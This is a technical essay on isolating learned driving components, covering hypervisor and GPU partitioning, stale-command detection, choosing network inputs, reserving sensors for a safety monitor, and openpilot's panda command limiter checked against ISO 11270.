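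Networks that share a GPU can also delay one another, as a cabin assistant might delay the motorway network. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares ways to divide a GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits both the computing units and the GPU's memory in hardware, gave the strongest isolation. On a data-centre GPU, it kept missed deadlines close to zero for a medium-sized network, though larger networks missed a few. Green Contexts, a software method, divides only the computing units. NVIDIA has since brought MIG to Jetson Thor. MIG may protect the motorway network from the assistant there, but the engineer still has to measure how much the GPU slows the processor cores, because the GPU and the cores share memory.

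### Power and heat

A partition can also fail because its two sides share a power supply. Martín and colleagues divided the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano into two equal halves and ran a network on each. Together the networks brought the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum speed. Both networks slowed down, and many results came too late. On the larger Jetson AGX Orin, which allows up to 50 watts, the same division gave almost perfect isolation.

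An engineer can prevent this by fixing the clock at a speed the board can sustain with every component fully loaded, and by testing at the highest temperature the vehicle will operate in. This makes the network slower in ordinary conditions, but its timing no longer depends on how busy the other components are. NVIDIA (2026) lists temperature, clock and voltage monitoring among IGX Thor's safety features, and the trusted side can use these signals to switch to the fallback before the network starts missing deadlines. A separate microcontroller with its own power supply avoids most of the problem.

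### Late and stale commands

Even with good partitions, the network's output will sometimes be late, and the trusted side has to detect this. Biondi and colleagues use a watchdog, a timer that triggers the switch to the safe controller if the output does not arrive in time.

The trusted side should measure the age of the image behind each command, not just the command's arrival time, because a stuck camera process can make the network produce punctual new commands from an old image. It can trigger the camera itself, record the time of each numbered image by its own clock and require the network's software to return the number with the command. Suppose the motorway network produces a command every 50 milliseconds, 60 milliseconds after the image. Just before the next command arrives, the current one is based on an image that is 110 milliseconds old. A limit of 150 milliseconds would allow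 a delay of 40 milliseconds but not a missed command. In 150 milliseconds the car travels 4.5 metres, and with a heading error of one degree it drifts about 8 centimetres sideways. This check catches delays and stuck software, but an attacker who controls the network's software could return a false number, so the trusted side still has to check the command itself.

When the two sides exchange data through shared memory, the trusted side should copy the command into its own memory, check the copy, and then send that copy to the actuators. If it checks the command in shared memory instead, the network's software can change the command after the check and before the trusted side sends it.

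### A network that balances a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues built two systems that combine most of these measures and published the full account in a journal in 2026. The first balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. Keeping the rod upright takes quick corrections, so the task is a demanding test of timing.

The CLARE hypervisor divides a chip with four main cores. Linux and the neural network get three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. A small real-time operating system gets one core and 256 megabytes. It runs the monitor and the safe controller, reads the sensors and drives the motor. Linux has no direct access to any device in the control loop. It receives the pendulum's state through one channel and returns a motor command through another, which holds only the latest value. CLARE also provides cache partitioning and memory budgets.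 Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether a fresh command has arrived and whether the safe controller can still recover the pendulum from its current state.

The state x consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the rod and the speeds at which they change. The monitor combines them into an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a table of 16 fixed weights. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and grows as it moves away from balance. The researchers chose P so that the safe controller should be able to recover the pendulum from every state with an index below 1. These states form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions, inside the true set of recoverable states, which nobody can calculate exactly.

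The network controls the motor until the index reaches 1. The safe controller then takes over until the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 corresponds to √0.1, or about 32 per cent, of the distance to the boundary. If a lean of 10 degrees alone gave an index of 1, the safe controller would have to bring the rod back to about 3 degrees before the network regained control. In one test, the researchers pushed the pendulum and the network made the state worse. The safe controller brought it back, and the network resumed control.

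This rule has a gap, which Nesti and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor checks the current state, but a command affects the next one. If the index is 0.97 and the network commands a strong push in the wrong direction, the pendulum may be beyond recovery by the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead and calculate the index for that state. The researchers left this step out because of the system's tight timing and limited resources, and because the ellipsoid is smaller than the true recoverable set. They never saw the failure in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable state, though they note that sampling cannot guarantee there are none.

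The reported timings suggest that a simple prediction would have fitted in the time available. Calculating the index requires about 20 multiplications and took at most 0.38 microseconds. A linear prediction of four numbers from the current state and the command needs about as many multiplications. A vehicle that follows this design should include such a prediction.

The time for the whole loop is a bigger concern. The controller runs every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, the state took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds to reach Linux, pass through the network and return as a command. Every sample met the deadline, but the slowest had only 0.024 milliseconds to spare, or 0.6 per cent of the period.

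That leaves almost no margin, because 3.976 milliseconds is the longest time in the test, not an upper limit. At one sample per cycle and 250 cycles a second, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation. If the loop missed an average of 3 deadlines in every 10,000 cycles, or one every 13 seconds, a test of this length would still have about a 5 per cent chance of recording no misses. The slowest sample also took nearly 14 times as long as the fastest, so Linux's timing varies widely even with a tiny network. The monitor detects a late command and can switch to the safe controller, so a late command is not dangerous in itself. But frequent switches would lose much of the network's advantage, and a slightly larger network might miss the deadline regularly.

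### A rover with divided sensors

The second system is a small four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Here both sides run Linux, because the researchers needed existing drivers for the sensors and motors. They removed internet access and unnecessary services from the trusted side's Linux and divided the board as follows.

| Resource | Trusted side | Network's side |
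|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Two | Two |
| Ethernet port | Lidar | Wireless connection |
| USB port | Motors | Camera |
| Main software | Lidar processing, monitor, speed limiter | Neural network, reader for a QR code at the finish |

The trusted side reduces each lidar scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It sends these to the network, which returns a speed and a turning rate. The messages travel through two buffers in shared memory, and each side can write to only one. In 10,000 trials with a 64-byte message, more than 99 per cent of round trips took 10 microseconds or less. The rover's control period is 100 milliseconds, so communication uses about a ten-thousandth of it. The pendulum's narrow margin therefore probably comes from Linux and the network rather than from the hypervisor's channels.

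The monitor uses only the lidar distances. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits the speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. To test this, the researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time.

They then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. At the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover moves at most 10 centimetres in that time. A car on the motorway would travel 3 metres before it began to brake.

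In the last test, a simulated attacker used the internet connection on the network's side to double the network's speed output, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, and it came closer to the walls. The monitor reduced the speed in the turns and on part of the straight, and the rover reached the finish without a collision or a safety stop.

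This shows that the speed limiter works when the network's commands are wrong. It barely tests the hypervisor, because the attack changed only a number that the trusted side was already checking. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the attack might not count as a proper cyber-attack. A harder test would give the attacker full control of Linux and let them try to overwrite the trusted side's memory, flood the memory bus or take over a device. The study also leaves out sensor faults. The monitor and the network depend on the same lidar, so if it fails to detect a glass door, both will be wrong.

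### From small networks to a car

The pendulum's network has 769 parameters and the rover's has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Both run on ordinary processor cores, without a GPU or other accelerator, so the results do not cover the interference that Zhang and Ma found. Nesti and colleagues expect larger networks to need an accelerator and leave that for future work, along with measurements of power consumption. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in the company that makes CLARE, so an independent test of CLARE's isolation would be valuable.

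The division took considerable work even at this scale. The team had to assign every sensor to a port and split the ports between the two sides, which made testing and debugging harder. The rover's trusted side needed two cores, one more than the pendulum's. The robot software sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the custom channel between the two sides took several attempts to get right.

If a motorway-driving network needs a GPU, a separate microcontroller is usually the better place for the torque limiter and a simple monitor. They need little computing power, and separating them means the engineer does not have to show that the GPU's memory traffic can never delay them. If the car drives without supervision, the fallback needs its own perception and therefore a second computer. A hypervisor makes more sense for a small robot with a small network, or for separating less critical functions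 on the network's own chip. If a hypervisor protects a safety function, the engineer should measure that function's slowest response while every other core, device and accelerator runs at full load.

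## Restricting what the component may sense and read

Partitioning keeps the motorway network's software out of the trusted side's memory, but the network still needs data. Any input can improve its driving but can also introduce an error, an attack or a misleading pattern. The engineer therefore lists every signal the car could supply and decides whether the network gets each one in full, in reduced form or not at all.

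### The inputs one by one

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's driverless taxis use their three main types of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape of the surroundings to within millimetres. Radar tracks how fast objects move and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The table adds the other signals in a modern car.

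| Input | What it adds for the motorway network | What can go wrong | Does the monitor need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front cameras | Lane markings, signs, brake lights | Low sun, dirt, printed patches in the scene | Only without another source for the lane position |
| Lidar | Distances and shapes, even at night | Fog, spray, false echoes | Yes, for obstacles and reflective lane markings |
| Radar | Speed of the cars ahead, even in fog | Echoes from bridges, jamming | Yes, for distance and closing speed |
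| Speed and yaw rate | The right torque for the speed | Sensor faults, shortcuts in training | Yes, always |
| Steering history | Smoother commands | The network copies its last command | Yes, to limit the rate of change |
| Other control units' messages | Little | Forged or faulty messages | A few, such as brake status |
| Detailed map | Road shape beyond the cameras' view | Roadworks, errors in the car's position | Useful as a second source for the lane |
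| Cabin cameras and microphones | Nothing | Leaks of private data | Only whether the driver is attentive |
| Internet | Traffic reports, new maps | Remote attacks on many cars at once | Not while driving |

The engineer should fill in the last column first, because the monitor has to work when the network fails. Several rows are then easy to fill in. For example, the motorway network does not need the cabin microphones or an internet connection to drive. The speed signal is harder because both the network and the monitor need it.

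### One-way and pre-processed feeds

A message on a classic CAN bus carries no proof of who sent it. If the computer running the learned component is connected directly to the bus, a hijacked entertainment unit on the same bus can send it a false speed. An attacker who controls that computer can use the same connection to send false messages to the brakes. If the computer can also reach the cabin microphones and the internet, the attacker can listen to the passengers.

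A one-way feed gives the network data from the bus without letting it send anything back over the same link. The trusted side reads the bus and passes selected values over a link with a transmitter at its own end and only a receiver at the network's end. Because the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, the trusted side keeps sending fresh values and numbers each message so that the network's software can detect gaps. The network's commands return on a separate link that accepts only a torque, a target speed and the number of the image they were based on.

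But a one-way link will still deliver a false speed or a malformed map file. The trusted side can reduce this risk by pre-processing the feed, as the rover's trusted side did when it turned each lidar scan into three distances. For the motorway network, it could compare the four wheel speeds, discard an implausible one and send the result as a two-byte number 20 times a second. That is 40 bytes a second in a fixed format, which leaves an attacker very little room to exploit a bug in the receiving software. Similarly, a driver-monitoring camera can send the trusted side a single bit indicating whether the driver is attentive, and no images.

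Camera images are much harder to reduce. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave a driving network at Waymo a top-down drawing of the scene instead of raw images. The drawing showed the lanes, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. This made it easy to test the network in simulation, but the network could not react to anything missing from the drawing. The drawing covered only 64 metres ahead, which a car at 30 metres per second travels in 2.1 seconds, so the researchers left out motorway driving. Another learned component normally makes such a drawing, and it belongs on the same side of the boundary as the driving network because it is learned too. A printed patch can still fool this component.

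### When more information makes driving worse

An input can cause harm even if it is accurate and no attacker has tampered with it. Most driving networks learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. If a signal predicts the driver's next action without causing it, the network may rely on that signal and ignore the road. Researchers call this causal confusion.

Bansal and colleagues found that using past motion as an input can lead to this error. Their network received the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. In a recording, a car near a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, so a network can learn to stop only when its recent positions show braking. When the network drives, no human starts the braking, and the car never stops. To make the network use other cues, they removed the past positions from half of the training examples. The final network behaved correctly in all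 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and in all 20 with and without other vehicles. However, every version they compared used this measure, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. Masking the dashboard solves the problem. For evidence from driving, the paper cites an earlier experiment that compared the same network with and without the car's motion history in a realistic video game. With the history, the network predicted recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and having 6.49 collisions against 3.38.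 The collision figures have wide error margins, but the other driving measures were also worse with the history.

Current speed can have a similar effect. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained networks on simulated town driving. A stopped car in the data usually stays stopped, for example at a red light, so the networks learned to associate zero speed with no acceleration and often failed to set off again. The share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of training data, which ranged from 2 to 100 hours.

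Codevilla and colleagues could not withhold the speed from their network, because it received one image at a time and needed the speed to decide when to accelerate or brake. Instead, they also trained it to estimate the speed from the image, so that it would rely more on the scene. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, although some cars still failed to set off.

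Newer networks also depend heavily on the speed signal. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, fed false speeds to VAD, an end-to-end driving model. When the speed input was always zero, the average error of VAD's planned path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, and its score on the simulated driving test Bench2Drive fell from 44.35 to 14.63. A two-branch design does not remove the need for a reliable speed signal. Their own model, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that interprets the scene without the car's speed and another that uses it, and combines the two plans. With the speed input at zero, its score fell from 49.47 to 19.91, almost as large a drop as VAD's. The split also blurred moving objects in the scene branch, and the researchers had to add a training step to correct this.

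Whether an input helps or harms a planner can depend on how the planner was trained. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner, a network trained only by imitating recordings, lost nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving when it also received data on the car's own motion. They trained their own small planner by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding it for staying close to the human's path. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving, it scored 90.38, against 53.64 for the same network trained by imitation alone. Trained this way, the planner drove better when it received the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate. A likely reason is that copying past motion stops working once the planner's own commands determine where the car goes during training.

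Causal confusion also affects networks that correct other networks. Suppose a robot's main model proposes an action b, a human operator replaces it with h, and a small network learns the correction h − b. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that if the small network receives b as an input, its task is equivalent to learning h from scratch, because it can predict h without relying on the main model and then subtract b. They withheld b, and two hours of human corrections raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. The baseline was the uncorrected robot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding b.

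Guo and colleagues consider causal confusion unsolved. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also lists copied actions among the shortcuts of learned planners, along with reliance on the car's own state and on the navigation system's next target point.

For the motorway network, a sensible starting point is to supply the speed and yaw rate but withhold the steering history and the network's own past commands. The engineer should also check whether the network can infer a withheld signal from its other inputs. For example, at 30 metres per second, two images taken 50 milliseconds apart show the road from positions 1.5 metres apart, so a network that receives both can work out the speed without a speed signal.

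### Reserving a sensor for the monitor

It may be worth withholding an input from the network if the monitor relies on it, even when the input is safe for the network to use. Suppose fog limits the cameras to 60 metres and a lorry has stopped in the lane. At 30 metres per second, with half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. If the monitor and the network both depend on cameras, they detect the lorry 30 metres too late, and the car hits it at about 19 metres per second (68 km/h). A monitor with a radar that detects the lorry at 150 metres can stop the car in time.

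The right sensor depends on what the monitor has to check. Radar measures distance and speed well but cannot detect painted lines. To check lane position, the monitor could use lidar, which detects the paint's brighter reflection, or a detailed map with an accurate satellite position. Fog impairs both lidar and cameras, so a lidar monitor for the lane does not replace a radar monitor for obstacles. A second camera of the same type helps if the first breaks, but low sun can blind both.

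Strictly speaking, the monitor needs a sensor that the network's errors do not depend on. The network may receive the same radar data if it still drives acceptably when the radar fails, but the engineer then has to prove this by testing. Withholding the radar data from the network is simpler. Both need the vehicle's speed, so the monitor can compare the wheel sensors with a second source, such as satellite positioning, and trigger the fallback if the two disagree. The monitor could also use the network's outputs, but these would contain the network's errors.

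### Do cars need more than cameras?

Reserving lidar or radar for the monitor may make the network drive worse. Waymo calls multiple sensor types "indispensable" and argues that driverless operation at scale needs cameras, lidar and radar together. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues in the French news article *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* that camera-only systems reach their safety limit well before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has extensive experience, but we cannot tell from its overall record how much of the effect comes from the sensors rather than the software and maps.

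Waymo also gives its system detailed maps, which it treats as another input and finds especially helpful in poor visibility. Withholding the maps from the network would have a drawback too.

One argument for using only cameras is that lidar, radar and constantly updated maps make a system more expensive and complex (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Elon Musk also argues that conflicting data from different sensors confuses the system and adds more risk than it removes, according to a machine-written Chinese news item, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). The same item reports that lidar now costs only thousands of yuan in China, which weakens the price argument.

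There is also evidence that cameras can support very good driving, at least in tests. *DriveZero* (2026) describes an end-to-end model with camera input that beat the human driver's score of 94.8 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show in *Driving on Memory* that NAVSIM is a poor test of seeing. They took a model that scored 93.7 with cameras and replaced the images with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot, along with the car's current motion and a navigation command. The model scored 91.1 without seeing the current traffic, compared with 72.9 when it had neither images nor stored data. The same replacement caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and each action affects what happens next.

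The main evidence from real roads comes from Tesla, which began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA (2026) extended its investigation of the company's Full Self-Driving system to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles after nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. The agency suspects a defect in the software that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. Just Auto reports that in several of the crashes the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

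A separate sensor could prevent this kind of common cause, because a camera-only car has no radar or lidar to detect what its cameras miss. But NHTSA has not finished its investigation, and we cannot tell from nine crashes how often the same cars would have crashed with radar. Tesla's own tests might help answer that. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that NHTSA has demanded material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", including test records and data.

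This dispute matters less for isolation, because the monitor can have its own sensors either way. If cameras are enough for the network, the engineer can reserve radar and lidar for the monitor without making the network drive worse. If Waymo is right, the network needs radar and lidar too, so the monitor should have its own units and at least one type of sensor that the network can do without. Musk's objection applies mainly to a system that has to merge conflicting data into one picture. A separate monitor can instead follow a fixed rule, such as slowing down when the radar detects an obstacle that the network's plan doesn't account for. The drawback is that the monitor will intervene unnecessarily whenever the obstacle turns out to be an echo from a bridge.

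If the car has an attentive driver, a reasonable first design is to use cameras for the motorway network and radar for the monitor. The case for giving the network every sensor type is stronger in a driverless car, which has to keep driving in conditions where a supervised system could hand over to the driver.

### Testing whether to withhold an input

An engineer can settle most of these questions by training the network with and without the input and comparing the results. Setting the input to zero in a finished network only shows how it handles a faulty signal, because the network processes the zero as a real reading. It doesn't show how well the network could drive if it were trained without the input.

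Each version needs several training runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different random seeds and found that its success rate could vary by up to 42 per cent in dense traffic, so a difference between one network from each version could be due to chance. The networks also have to drive in simulation, with each command affecting the next image, because the worse driver can score higher on recordings. Bansal and colleagues' basic version matched recorded driving more closely than their final one, but the final one drove far better. Success in the simulation also has to depend on current traffic, or removing the cameras may make little difference to performance.

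Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the motorway network should receive the lidar that the monitor uses. The test covers ordinary trips and 10,000 rare cases, such as roadworks, fog and stopped vehicles, with these invented results:

| Result | With lidar | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips completed without an override | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Rare cases with a dangerous command | 100 | 150 |
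| Dangerous commands that the monitor misses | 20 | 3 |

The network performs better on its own with lidar, but more of its dangerous commands get past the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 2 per cent of dangerous commands when engineers insert them at random. If its misses were unrelated to the network's errors, it would miss about 2 of the 100 dangerous commands with lidar and 3 of the 150 without. It actually misses 20 with lidar, ten times the expected number, which suggests that the same lidar errors mislead both the network and the monitor. Withholding the lidar from the network makes it issue 50 per cent more dangerous commands, but cuts the number that reach the wheels from 20 to 3. It also raises the number of justified overrides in the rare cases from 80 to 147 and causes slightly more interruptions on ordinary trips.

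If the monitor had missed only 2 commands from the version with lidar, the engineer should let the network use lidar. As with the pendulum's deadlines, joint failures can still occur even if a test of 10,000 cases records none. The engineer should repeat the comparison whenever the training method changes, because Canevaro and colleagues found that the same inputs could lower the score under one method and raise it under another.

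## Limiting what the component may command

Even with well-chosen inputs, the motorway network will sometimes request the wrong torque or speed. The trusted side can reduce the harm with a limiter, a small piece of verified software that every command must pass through to reach the actuators. The limiter uses the command, the car's speed and a few signals from the driver's controls, but not the lane's position, so it is simple enough to test far more thoroughly than the network.

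### Choosing the level of the command

An engineer first has to decide what kind of command to limit, because each kind controls something different.

| Command | What a limit on it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | How hard the driver must pull to resist | The same torque turns the car by different amounts at different speeds |
| Steering angle | How sharply the car turns at a known speed | The motor may use a high torque to hold the angle against the driver |
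| Acceleration | How quickly the speed changes | Other software has to turn it into the right pedal or brake pressure |
| Planned path | Where the car will be in a few seconds | Checking it properly requires knowledge of the road |
| Request to another controller | Whatever that controller's own limits cover | The engineer depends on limits that a supplier wrote |

Drive-by-wire kits, which let a computer operate a car's controls, often accept several kinds of command. *Program Listing for File dispatch.hpp*, from the Robot Operating System (ROS) documentation, defines steering commands as a torque, an angle, a curvature or a yaw rate. The controller described in *ULC UserGuide RevA06*, a manual for such a kit, accepts a speed, or an acceleration between −6 and 3 metres per second squared, and works the pedals itself.

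A limit on steering-wheel angle has to change with speed. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 14 to 1, ignoring tyre slip, a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second means a bend with a radius of 300 metres, which takes about 7.5 degrees at the steering wheel. At 10 metres per second, the same acceleration takes about 67 degrees. A fixed limit of 67 degrees would allow nine times the intended acceleration on the motorway, far more than the tyres can provide, while a fixed limit of 7.5 degrees would leave the car unable to turn a corner in town.

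In 2025, the open-source system openpilot switched to speed-dependent limits for cars that accept a steering angle. Its developers at comma.ai redesigned the limits when they added support for Tesla cars, so that the maximum sideways acceleration and its rate of change stay the same at all speeds. The release note, *openpilot 0.9.9*, announced the same scheme for Ford, Nissan and some Toyota cars.

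openpilot applies its limits at the actuator command. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outside study of the code, openpilot's network outputs a desired curvature and acceleration, and ordinary software on the same computer converts them into a torque or an angle before the limiter checks them.

### The microcontroller between openpilot and the car

openpilot replaces a car's factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The neural network runs on a device behind the windscreen, and a separate microcontroller called the panda connects that device to the car's CAN bus. The panda passes or blocks each message. It runs a small program in C with its own rules for each type of car.

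In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the main device. The company therefore lets users change the models, tuning and sensors, as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

This separation has been useful as the network has taken over more of the driving. Older versions used a hand-written optimiser to turn the network's predicted path into a feasible one. *openpilot 0.10* removed what remained of that optimiser from steering, and from speed control in the experimental mode. The network that followed in 2026 learned to drive entirely inside a simulator that was also a neural network. Few engineers would want to argue for the safety of that training process, and a limiter on separate hardware means they don't have to make that argument for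 the hazards it covers.

The panda is not an ASIL D device, however, and the hazard of too much steering is graded ASIL D. openpilot therefore steers only through the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance. The car's own steering unit limits the torque it applies in response, usually according to speed. A manufacturer copying the panda has to keep such limits in the steering unit or build the limiter itself to ASIL D.

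### Six limits in order

The first limit is a list of permitted messages. When the panda starts, it sends nothing on the car's buses until the main device selects the rules for a particular car, which define the messages that may pass. A development mode lets everything through, but comma.ai disables it in released versions. For the motorway network, the list could contain one steering message and one acceleration message, and the limiter would drop a diagnostic command or a door-unlocking message without examining its content.

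The limiter should also fill in any field that affects safety. In the drive-by-wire kit documented by ROS, each steering command includes its own maximum turning rate, and the value 255 means no limit. If the network's side can write that field, a software error can turn off the rate limit.

The next limit is on the range of values the component may command. In 2018 comma.ai required every version of openpilot to keep acceleration below 2 metres per second squared and braking below 3.5. The braking limit reduces the danger of unnecessary hard braking, but it also lengthens the stopping distance when hard braking is needed. From 30 metres per second, a car needs 129 metres to stop at 3.5 metres per second squared and 75 metres at 6. The car's factory emergency braking should therefore stay active and bypass the limiter, as it does in openpilot's Tesla version.

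A limiter can reduce an excessive command to the limit or block it. Reducing it makes driving smoother but lets a faulty network hold the steering at the limit indefinitely. The panda blocks the command. openpilot's main software already applies its own limits before sending a command, so an excessive one that reaches the panda is a sign of a fault.

The third limit is on how fast the torque may change. An older version of openpilot's software for General Motors cars represents the maximum of 3 newton-metres as 300 units and sends about 33 commands a second. Each command may raise the torque by at most 10 units or lower it by at most 15. The torque takes 0.9 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum and 1.5 seconds to swing from full left to full right. A limiter that copies this rule has to measure the rate with its own clock. If it only compares each message with the last one, a faulty sender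 can raise the torque ten times as fast by sending ten times as many messages.

The panda also keeps a variable called "controls allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake pedal. While it is false, the panda blocks the messages that steer or accelerate the car. Releasing the brake does not restore permission, so the driver has to engage the system again. Pressing the accelerator can cancel permission too, but comma.ai made this optional because other driver-assistance systems let the driver accelerate while they steer. These signals have to come from the car's own controls, because if the network's computer could imitate the cruise-control button's message, it could set the variable to true itself.

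Commands also have to expire. The drive-by-wire kit uses a timeout of 100 milliseconds. openpilot's main device sends the panda a regular heartbeat, and if the heartbeats stop, the panda goes back to sending nothing. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* also describes a hardware timer that restarts the panda if its program hangs. A heartbeat shows only that the process sending it is still running, so each steering command needs its own deadline.

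The last limit is on the total effect of commands over time. A steady sideways acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared is well within any range limit, but it moves the car across the 0.85 metres of spare room in the lane in 4.1 seconds. Limiting the total is hard for steering, because a real bend also needs a steady command. At 30 metres per second, a car following a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres turns 1.7 degrees every second for as long as the bend lasts.

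Braking is easier to limit. ISO's lane keeping assistance standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 11270, 2014), lets a lane-keeping action slow the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. If the deceleration exceeds 1 metre per second squared, the action may slow the car by no more than 5 metres per second in total. At the maximum deceleration, the car reaches that limit after 1.7 seconds.

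### Testing the limiter

The rules for each car are part of *opendbc*, comma.ai's open-source library for reading a car's data and sending it commands. According to the description in a recent copy, a program automatically searches the safety code for common errors and for violations of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C in safety-related systems. Separate tests for each supported type of car also run automatically to check that the code blocks and passes the right messages, and together they must execute every line of the safety code.

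Executing every line is a fairly weak requirement for a test suite. Suppose one line blocks any torque above 300 or below −300 units. A single test with a torque of 400 executes that line, but it would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the negative limit. Mutation testing tools find such gaps by making a small change to the code, such as deleting one of the two limits, and running the tests again. If they all still pass, a test is missing.

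comma.ai's first mutation tool took 45 minutes. In 2026 the company replaced it with one that takes 30 seconds, as *openpilot 0.11* reports, which makes it practical to run after every change. The company also stopped testing every possible value and now concentrates on values around each threshold, which cut the time for the safety tests by 31 per cent. For the example above, those values would be 300, 301, −300 and −301. This is sensible for simple comparisons, but an engineer should keep a few extreme values too. A very large number can turn into a small one if the code stores it in too few bits, and tests near the threshold would not reveal that.

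Other tests run on the hardware. *Welcome to panda* describes a setup that loads the program onto every current version of the panda, repeats some of the safety checks, and measures how long messages take to pass through. According to *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, comma.ai also tests each release in cars. Under the rules on the same page, anyone who publishes a version with modified safety code must keep the full set of tests, pass all of them, and add tests for whatever they changed.

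All of this is good evidence that the panda enforces the limits comma.ai wrote down, but it doesn't show whether a driver can cope with a car that steers at those limits.

### One metre in 0.9 seconds

*Safety* requires that the car not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Its limits come from ISO 11270 and from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. It states that at maximum steering the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways.

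ISO 11270 sets a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the car reached that acceleration instantly, it would move 1 metre sideways in √(2 × 1 / 3) = 0.82 seconds. But the standard recommends limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. If the acceleration builds up steadily at that rate, it reaches its maximum after 0.6 seconds. By then the car has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 metres and is moving sideways at 0.9 metres per second. The remaining 0.82 metres take another 0.5 seconds, for a total of 1.1 seconds.

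openpilot's figure lies between the two because of how ISO measures jerk. The limit applies to the average over half a second, so the acceleration may jump to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres per second squared at once, provided it then stays there for half a second. Rising to 3 after that, the car covers 1 metre in 0.88 seconds. The stated 0.9 seconds is therefore close to the fastest movement the standard recommends. A real steering motor can't produce an instant jump, so most cars would take somewhat longer.

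### Whether the driver can react in time

A driver who reacts after 0.9 seconds is already too late to keep the car in its lane. The car has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and it keeps drifting until the driver has cancelled its sideways speed. The table shows the total drift, assuming that as soon as the driver reacts, the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in the opposite direction.

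| Driver starts to correct after | Steady build-up | Fastest build-up under ISO 11270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.53 m | 1.19 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.52 m | 2.57 m |

The car stays in its lane in only one of the four cases. The 0.7 seconds is the reaction time that NHTSA cited for disengaged drivers, and those drivers had a warning. Drivers may do better with their hands on the wheel, since they feel it move and their grip resists the motion, and will probably do worse with their hands in their laps.

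ISO 11270 covers systems that help a driver stay in the lane and excludes systems that drive without driver involvement, such as a hand on the wheel. ISO is revising the standard, and the abstract of the new version also excludes systems that steer continuously to reduce the driver's work. openpilot steers continuously, so its limits come from a standard written for a different kind of system.

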